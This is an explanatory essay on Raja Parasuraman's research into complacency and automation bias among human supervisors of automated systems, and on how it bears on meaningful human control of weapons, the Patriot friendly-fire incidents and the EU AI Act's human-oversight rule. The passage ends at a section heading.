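# How Raja Parasuraman's automation research shapes debates on human oversight of AI

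## What Parasuraman found about people who supervise machines

Raja Parasuraman (1950–2015) was a psychologist who taught at the Catholic University of America and later at George Mason University. He worked in human factors, the study of how people and equipment perform together, and spent much of his career studying pilots, air traffic controllers and other operators whose job is to watch an automated system and step in when it fails.

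Many current proposals for governing artificial intelligence give somebody that same job. They call for human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Whether this protects anyone depends in part on how reliably people notice a machine's failures, which Parasuraman and his colleagues began to measure in flight simulations in the early 1990s. Their results are mostly discouraging, but they hold under particular conditions.

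### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named three problems in how people use and introduce automation. They defined automation as a machine performing a function that a person used to perform; Parasuraman later added functions that a person could perform. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which AI researchers usually call overreliance. It leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to let its output skew their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate functions without properly considering the effect on the people who must work with the result.

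Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley treated abuse as a cause of both misuse and disuse. When engineers automate whatever they can, the operator is left with the remaining tasks, a job that nobody planned. Someone whose remaining job is to watch a system that nearly always works will probably monitor it poorly, which is misuse. If a warning goes off all day, the operator will eventually turn it off, which is disuse.

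False alarms of that sort are a common cause of disuse, and arithmetic shows why designers find them so hard to avoid. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 case in 1,000, and a seemingly good alarm catches 99% of hazards but also sounds in 5% of safe cases. Over 100,000 cases, there will be 100 hazards, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound in 5% of the 99,900 safe cases, producing 4,995 false alarms. The operator will therefore hear 5,094 alarms, of which 99, or about 2%, are real.

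Even if the alarm caught every hazard, the share of real alarms would still be about 2%, because nearly all alarms come from safe cases. To make even half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. With the same sensor, that requires raising the threshold at which the alarm sounds, which makes it miss more hazards. Parasuraman and Riley complained that designers often set this threshold without considering the base rate, meaning how common the hazard is.

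Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied the point to cars. Because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of warnings would precede a real one, even with the sensitive, low-false-alarm systems engineers had built. A driver who learned to ignore the alarm in the example above would be right 98% of the time. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and it can cancel the alarm's value. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who showed that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

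### The 1993 complacency experiments

Misuse took longer to demonstrate. People in aviation talked about "complacency" well before an experiment had shown that it made operators miss things. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) set out to show this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*.

Forty people took part in two experiments, each completing four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, they had to track a target by hand, manage the fuel, and watch the engine gauges at the same time. An automated monitor was supposed to catch faults on the gauges, and participants had to spot the ones it missed. For some participants, the monitor's reliability stayed constant, either at 88% of faults or at a little over half. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

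Participants detected 33% of the automated monitor's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, whether the monitor's reliability was constant or varied.

The faults were visible, but people missed them because they had other work to do and had stopped looking, or at least had stopped looking often enough. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, and the word has since come to mean monitoring an automated system less than one should, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. The problem went away when people had nothing else to do, but those sessions lasted only half an hour, so the result may not hold for someone who watches gauges for a whole shift.

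The simulation was also unrealistic because the monitor had to fail fairly often to produce meaningful percentages, while real cockpit equipment seldom fails. If 20 minutes of steady behaviour was enough to make people look away, months of it would presumably not make them watch more closely, though the 1993 data are not enough to confirm this.

### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, introduced the field's other main term, "automation bias", in the mid-1990s. It means using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the project, Skitka separates two errors that result from it. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no warning. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice,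 either without checking other sources or despite what they show.

The standard demonstration is an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. Eighty students worked with a basic flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red. Half of them used instruments alone, while the other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right.

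The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had no aid responded to almost 97% of them, while students with the aid responded to 59%, missing an average of 2.44 of the six. The aid also gave wrong advice six times, and students followed it on about 65% of those occasions, or an average of 3.92 times. Of the 39 participants whose answers Skitka analysed, all but one followed the wrong advice at least once, and nine followed it all six times.

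When asked afterwards, these students underrated the aid, putting the accuracy of its directives at about 82% on average when the true figure was 94%. Yet they had followed it against gauges that they knew to be correct, so trust in the ordinary sense does not seem to have driven them. A better predictor was whether they felt the aid let them off-load responsibility. Participants who agreed that it did made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66.

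Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the experiment to the industry and concluded that the gap in performance "should set off alarm bells of concern about modern cockpit design". But Skitka's report shows that students with the aid did better over all 100 events, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 without it. Judging roughly from the averages, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong.

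If missing an event does the same harm whether or not the aid announced it, the students were better off with the aid, even with the bias. But if automation tends to get the unusual and dangerous events wrong, as it may well do in a real cockpit, then 11 extra correct responses to routine events do little to make up for the six lost. The experiment could not address this difference in harm because all its events were equally unimportant.

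### Four functions and ten levels

The aid in that experiment detected events and also told people what to do about them. People made omission errors when it missed an event and commission errors when it gave wrong advice, which suggests that "how automated is this system?" is too coarse a question.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can set the level of automation separately for each function, from fully manual to fully automatic. An air traffic system, for instance, might, without human help, collect radar data and work out which aircraft will come too close to each other, while a controller chooses the manoeuvre and a pilot flies it.

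The model uses a ten-level scale for the choice of action that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed in the 1970s. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 10, the computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person. The scale has since drawn criticism, much of it from people concerned with military systems.

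An operator who isn't paying attention and does nothing stops the machine at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. Level 5 is therefore much safer when the operator does nothing, but it offers less protection when the operator approves by habit. The students in the 1999 experiment had more control than level 5 gives, since the aid could only recommend and they had to press every button themselves, yet they followed its wrong advice 65% of the time.

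The model is also a procedure for deciding what to automate. Parasuraman and colleagues start from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A designer who follows them picks a type and level of automation and first asks how it will affect the performance of the person who works with it. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision are secondary criteria. Engineers more often start with reliability, so they would accept a reliable machine that makes its supervisor inattentive, whereas a designer following this procedure might reject it.

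### Why inattention grows

For some fifteen years, researchers on complacency and researchers on automation bias worked mostly side by side. The complacency experiments concerned monitoring by people with too much to do. Those on automation bias concerned decisions, and the usual explanation was a mental shortcut: following the aid is easier than thinking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and argued that the two phenomena overlap, with attention at the centre of each. (Dietrich Manzey is a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology.)

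The link between complacency and automation bias is clearest in omission errors. A student who misses a gauge in the red because the aid gave no alert does just what participants in the 1993 study did. Commission errors also involve a failure of attention when a correct gauge is in plain view, because a person who follows wrong advice must either not look at the gauge or look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey allowed that decision shortcuts also play a part. They found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice did not overcome complacency and that neither training, instructions nor teamwork reliably prevented automation bias.

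Their model also explains how inattention builds up. A person's tendency towards complacency depends on their attitudes, the system's reliability and consistency, and how much other work competes for their attention. Someone with that tendency checks the machine a little less. Because the machine usually works, they usually save effort without any bad consequence, which strengthens the tendency and makes them a little more likely to miss the next check. This continues until the machine fails and they notice, which weakens the tendency.

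A more reliable machine prolongs complacency because it gives the operator fewer failures to learn from. Suppose one fault occurs a day and the automated monitor misses one in 1,000. An operator who has stopped checking can then expect to go nearly three years before a missed fault shows that checking is needed. If the monitor missed one in ten, that would take about ten days.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether that failure was the first or second they had met. The failures had stronger effects than the stretches of trouble-free work. This is mildly encouraging, as it suggests that one bad experience can undo much of the carelessness that has built up. It also raises the possibility of deliberately exposing people to a failure beforehand, in a harmless setting.

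### Is it complacent to trust a reliable machine?

In 2000, the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged an assumption behind all of this work, that the people in the experiments should have been checking more. They argued that attention is limited and a sensible operator directs it where it is likely to be useful. If a machine hardly ever fails, a sensible operator checks it rarely and will sometimes miss a failure, so a miss doesn't show whether the operator was diligent. To call a person complacent, a researcher must work out how often an ideal operator would have looked and show that this person looked less often. The 1993 experiments counted detected failures and had no such benchmark.

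The objection is a good one, and it fits part of the 1993 data rather well. People caught nearly everything when watching was their only task and far less when it took time from other tasks, which is how someone rationing attention would behave. But the objection does not fit all the data, because some people were watching too little by almost any standard. The 33% figure covers both people whose monitor caught 88% of faults and people whose monitor caught barely more than half, and the second monitor clearly deserved close watching. If the two groups were the same size, then even if everyone with the better monitor had detected no failures at all, the people with the worse one could have averaged only 66%, still short of the 82% that people managed with a monitor whose reliability varied.

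In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey supplied the missing benchmark for measuring complacency. They had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to inspect to verify each diagnosis, and they recorded which ones each participant inspected. They defined complacency as how far a participant's checks fell short of those needed. They found a lot of it, and the participants who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have large shortfalls.

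Some participants had encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest had only heard that the aid could err. Those who had encountered errors checked more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimistic conclusion about training still holds, but only narrowly, because the right kind of practice reduces the problem without eliminating it.

The practice has to be of the right kind, however. In a companion experiment, also with 24 participants, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave people practice with an aid that sometimes failed to raise the alarm (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). The people who had this practice became more watchful for missing alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses, and they made as many commission errors as people without the practice.

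The new benchmark only partly answers Moray and Inagaki. It shows how much checking a person needs to do to be certain that a diagnosis is right, but not that certainty is worth the effort. If an aid is wrong with probability *p*, and an uncaught error causes a loss *L*, then a check that would catch the error is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than the loss from doing the check. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses, a check takes one minute, and a wrong diagnosis takes two hours to put right. An operator who verifies every diagnosis uses 1,000 minutes to save 120, so the person who counts as complacent under the benchmark is the one behaving sensibly. The benchmark is about right, however, if a wrong diagnosis can kill the crew.

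In Skitka's experiment, students could check a directive by glancing at another part of the same screen, and they estimated that nearly one directive in five was wrong. Skipping the check is therefore hard to defend as a sensible way to save effort. But the students were taking part for course credit, and pressing the wrong button had no consequences for them.

Other researchers have tried to account for the demands on attention in the benchmark itself. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation where one task is automated, and identifies the way with the lowest penalty. That pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, contrary to what one would expect from Moray and Inagaki's argument. When applied to data from earlier experiments, the model also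 gave a higher penalty to the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation, so by this measure they were not conserving attention sensibly. This conclusion depends on the penalties chosen for the model, and an operator who judged the seriousness of a missed fault differently could reject it.

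## Meaningful human control of weapons

A soldier who has to approve each strike that a computer proposes is in much the same position as the students in Skitka's experiment. If the soldier approves whatever the computer proposes, the computer has in effect chosen the target, even though the soldier formally makes the decision and could refuse.

The control that soldier lacks came to be called "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36, a British campaign group, with putting the idea at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons. From 2013 the group circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

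Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, observe that few people would accept a machine using force without any human control. They add that pressing a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clear awareness of what is happening, shouldn't count as control either. They therefore call for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, enough time to intervene and someone accountable for the result.

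### Tracking and tracing

That list describes what helps a person exercise control but doesn't define control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. For a system of people and machines, this becomes two conditions, tracking and tracing.

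Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Suppose a commander wants to destroy fuel trucks, but only if no civilians are nearby. A weapon that recognises trucks but cannot detect civilians will fire whether or not civilians are present. It does what its programmers built it to do, but it fails the tracking condition because the commander's reason for holding fire has no effect on its behaviour.

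Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system and who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for the system's effects. The condition addresses the fear of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine kills someone and nobody is fairly to blame.

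Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. A designer or commander might satisfy both by setting suitable limits in advance, and even an operator who triggers each strike might not satisfy either. This is the account's main attraction, though critics of autonomous weapons may see it as a loophole.

Parasuraman's experiments are more relevant to tracking than to tracing. A trained operator who is looking elsewhere is still "in a position to understand" the system, so inattention need not break the chain of responsibility. But inattention does make the operator and machine together less responsive to reasons. If an operator catches only a third of a machine's failures, as in the constant-reliability sessions of 1993, human reasons affect the outcome in at most a third of those failures. The philosophical account does not specify how much responsiveness is enough.

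### From the cockpit to the command post

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, brought the psychology of automation into the discussion of military command. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argued against high levels of automation in settings where conditions change quickly and no aid can be perfectly reliable. Once a computer has offered a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it, especially under time pressure. She preferred to automate repetitive work and keep the operator active in the decision.

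In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) worried that an interface could act as a "moral buffer", letting its users feel less responsible for what they do through it. This fits Skitka's finding that students who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility made more commission errors. Cummings cites Parasuraman for the levels of automation and for his work with Riley on misuse.

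Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman tested the problem with a military task in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). They had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units under time pressure. They compared an aid that only organised the information with three that recommended engagements, and they varied how often the aids were right.

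People decided faster when the aid was right. They chose correctly 89% of the time without an aid, but only 70% of the time when an aid was wrong. Accuracy fell most when the aid was usually reliable and recommended a specific choice. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee a perfect recommendation to give people organised information instead, or a way to inspect the raw data.

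The value of such an aid depends on how often it errs. If it is right 80% of the time, and its users are 70% accurate when it is wrong, they must be about 94% accurate when it is right to match the 89% accuracy of people working alone. If the aid is right less than about 63% of the time, its users could not match that accuracy even if they never erred when it was right. It might still be worth having for its speed, since a late decision in air defence can be as bad as a wrong one.

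Eighteen people is a small sample, and behavioural research on automation bias in military settings remains scarce. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system and others from a human analyst, after which they could change their answers.

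The participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone, so their results are only weak evidence that a short introduction to AI would make soldiers worse supervisors than no introduction. Most of the participants would also never have made a decision about a real aircraft, and their mistakes in the study could not kill anyone.

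### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks and classifies incoming objects and can engage them automatically or with an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

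A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. The descending aircraft appeared to be heading for the Patriot battery, and the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery got no valid reply to its electronic request for identification, and the board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

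The board found that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The crew's mistake was a commission error, but unlike Skitka's students, they had no reliable gauges to check. They had authority to hold fire but very little independent information and almost no time, so a more attentive crew might well have done the same.

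Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts the F/A-18 case in *Army of None* (2018). Operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched without any further decision to fire. The people involved had a place in the chain of command but evidently did not fully understand what their order would do.

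The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties while Iraq had fired nine ballistic missiles at Patriot-defended areas. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. If the system misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Largely automatic operation makes sense against a mass missile attack, when people are too slow to respond, but Iraq's attacks were sparse and many friendly aircraft were flying.

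*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts the Army's use of the Patriot with the Navy's use of its Aegis air-defence system. It argues that training and doctrine can build automation bias into an organisation. But the contrast doesn't prove that keeping people in charge is enough. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, misread data that correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, and shot it down, killing 290 people.

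In Drone Wars' *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that to control an air defence system, people must understand how it picks targets, grasp the situation and be able to question its choices. They conclude that decades of added automation have eroded all three abilities, while governments have come to accept the reduced human role as normal.

### In, on or out of the loop

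Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons into three categories that have become standard in the debate. With a human "in the loop", the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects targets and uses force by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it needs no human input.

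These terms give little information about the quality of the decision. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, raises the concern that "in the loop" could mean simply pressing a button to start an attack. The roboticist and campaigner Noel Sharkey wanted finer distinctions, and his *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) sets out five levels. These correspond roughly to the loop categories and the ten-level scale as follows.

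| Sharkey's level | Loop category | Nearest point on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| A person deliberates about the target before any attack | In | 1 |
| The program lists targets and a person chooses | In | 2–4 |
| The program selects a target and a person must approve | In | 5 |
| The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | On | 6 |
| The program selects a target and attacks with no person involved | Out | 7–10 |

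Sharkey accepts an attack that a person has deliberated about if that person knows the current situation, has time to think and can abort. He applies the same standard to choosing a target from a list. He worries that people may take the top target on a ranked list "unless sufficient time and attentional space is given for deliberative reasoning". He rejects having a person merely approve an attack, even though this keeps a human in the loop, because automation bias can make the approval meaningless.

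Sharkey's source for automation bias is a 1996 chapter by Mosier and Skitka in a book Parasuraman co-edited, so Parasuraman's link to that part of the argument is indirect. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) then adapted Sharkey's levels into "if-then" rules, under which a weapon's mission, location and way of working would determine what form of human control the law requires.

Other researchers think levels are the wrong tool altogether. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), objected that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions that can both be high. A digital camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when.

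Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how people and robots work together, have a different complaint, which is that levels of autonomy record who does a task but miss how people and machines depend on each other throughout a joint task. In *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018), they and Paul Feltovich urged designers to work out these dependencies, such as what each party needs to see of the other and how each can redirect the other. The Defense Science Board had already recommended in 2012 that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy.

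Parasuraman's four-function model addresses part of this criticism because it rates each function separately instead of giving the whole system one number. It would show that the Patriot's analysis was highly automated even when a person approved the shot. It doesn't address Shneiderman's objection, because within each function more automation still means less for the person to do. It also doesn't fully address Johnson and Bradshaw's. A designer who rates analysis and choice separately could record the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as having real control over the choice, even though the machine's wrong analysis had left them with almost nothing to base it on.

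### What governments have agreed

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons and cannot transfer accountability to machines. These principles are not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is still no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

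Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, described the treaty's review conference of 16–20 November 2026 as a chance to discuss the basis for a future instrument. The states did not agree to negotiate a new protocol. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), they told the expert group to keep drafting rules until 2028 and to recommend whether the text should be binding.

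US policy is more detailed. The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, stressed in *War on the Rocks* that it does not require a human in the loop.

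That version may soon be replaced, if it hasn't been already. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

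Both the Geneva principles and the 2023 directive deal mainly with the operator's authority. The principles assign responsibility but don't address whether the responsible person is paying attention. The directive goes somewhat further, calling for training in a system's limits and for interfaces that trained operators can easily understand, which should help operators who are looking at the screen. But it sets no standard for how often an operator must catch the machine's errors. It also exempts from senior review certain supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks, a job much like the Patriot's.

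A separate US-led declaration on military AI, issued in 2023, names automation bias and calls on states to train personnel to reduce it. The declaration is not binding, and experiments on training provide only limited support for relying on it.

Congress may also require that the people in control of these weapons have a means of intervening and adequate monitoring data. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft with these requirements in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. If the military recorded what the operator had seen and done in each incident, it could begin to measure how well people supervise these weapons outside a simulator.

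## The EU AI Act's rule on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further than the US-led declaration on military AI by naming automation bias in binding law. The Act does not cover military systems, but it will require companies that sell AI for sensitive civilian uses to address the bias, though it is less clear exactly what they must do.

### What Article 14 requires

The Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring, education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission, which drafted the Act, estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market were high-risk.

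The Act places duties on providers and deployers. A company that develops software for ranking job applicants and sells it under its own name is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

The current text of the oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

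Point 4(b) of the article adds that overseers must be able to "remain aware" that people may trust the output automatically or too much, a tendency it calls automation bias. This legal requirement is modest because an overseer can be well aware of the bias and still have it, and the provider only has to do what is "appropriate and proportionate".

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace the Act's reference to automation bias to the Commission's draft of 21 April 2021. They believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the legislative record to explain why it names only this one. The European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and mentioned "experiments", but the final Act's recitals omit this warning.

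No document connects Parasuraman to the drafting of the clause, but he has influenced how legal scholars read it. Laux and Ruschemeier cite his 2010 review with Manzey for the view that automation bias is mainly a matter of attention. If that is right, being aware of the bias may not do much by itself to prevent it. A driver who knows that long journeys make people sleepy will still get sleepy, but may decide to take a break.

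### How the measures compare with the experiments

Parasuraman and Manzey found that briefings and instructions to verify an aid's advice do not reliably reduce automation bias, but that practice with an aid that makes mistakes can help. A provider that adds a warning to the manual will therefore probably change very little. Supplying a training mode with planted errors might help, but Article 14 doesn't clearly require it.

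The Act adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Around 2000, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone. But crew members shared a task, so each could leave the checking to the other. The Act's requirement for separate verification might prevent this, depending on how deployers organise the work.

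The difference could be large. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If the two judge independently, 16% of false matches will get past both, compared with 40% if the second reviewer always goes along with the first. Real pairs probably fall in between, because even reviewers who never speak see the same suggestion from the same machine, and a close lookalike may fool them both. Adding a second reviewer also means losing more true matches. If each reviewer rejects 10% of them, two independent reviewers will reject 19%.

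The two-person rule also has a broad exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Being able to override or stop a system helps only if the overseer notices that something is wrong, and participants in the 1993 experiments often failed to notice.

Accountability has better experimental support, though Article 14 does not make overseers answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it with 181 participants in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors.

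However, it matters what people have to account for. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may not dare to override a system in case it later proves to have been right. If an official gets the blame for overruling correct advice but not for following wrong advice, accountability could make automation bias worse.

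### Who is responsible, and how anyone could prove it

Laux and Ruschemeier object that point 4(b) puts the duty on providers, although many causes of automation bias lie with deployers. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but not the overseers' fatigue, training or workload. For example, a company that sells software to a benefits office can design a clear screen, but the office decides whether a caseworker reviews 20 files a day or 200.

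Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that deployers must also make their overseers aware of the bias, as far as the deployers control its causes.

They also worry that providers will only tell overseers that the bias exists and consider the duty done. They argue that Article 14 calls for *effective* oversight, so a warning that changes nothing would not comply. That seems sensible, but the duty does not apply yet, and courts may prefer a narrower reading.

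Even on the stricter reading, a breach would be difficult to prove. If a caseworker approves a wrong recommendation to refuse someone benefits, that one decision can't show whether the caseworker deferred to the machine or read the file carefully and made the same mistake. Researchers detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and re-creating those conditions for a lawsuit would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the records for signs of inattention, such as approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the file. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle requirements of this kind.

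People also sometimes disagree about the right decision. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a provider states that its software should select each group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But one more woman would have made the numbers equal, and an overseer might reasonably consider the choice fair. If the overseer accepts it, an outsider will struggle to tell whether that was automation bias or good judgement.

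Efforts to correct automation bias can also go too far. A provider that fears a fine might attach warnings to every output, and overseers would then start to reject good advice, which is disuse. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on automation bias may reflect a preference for disuse, because it at least leaves the decision with a person. But disuse may harm a patient whose doctor overrules a correct diagnosis.

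### An experiment with discriminatory advice

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who acted as applicants for jobs and loans. These participants added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a sum of money, which the experimenters tripled, and decided how much of it to send back to the lender.

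The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

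The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women and Germans, while those with the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the bias against men but did not reduce the nationality bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues nonetheless concluded that they had observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

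These results are compatible because a small influence that always pushes in the same direction can reverse a small preference. Overseers can therefore overrule a machine often and still pass on its bias. An employer whose staff rejected nearly half of the software's recommendations might think its oversight was working well.

The experiment provides less evidence about point 4(b). The warning was about the model's bias, not the overseers' tendency to rely on the model. Nobody used the generic model without a warning, so we can't tell how much the warning helped.

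In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should continuously monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions instead of relying on individual overseers alone.

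### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

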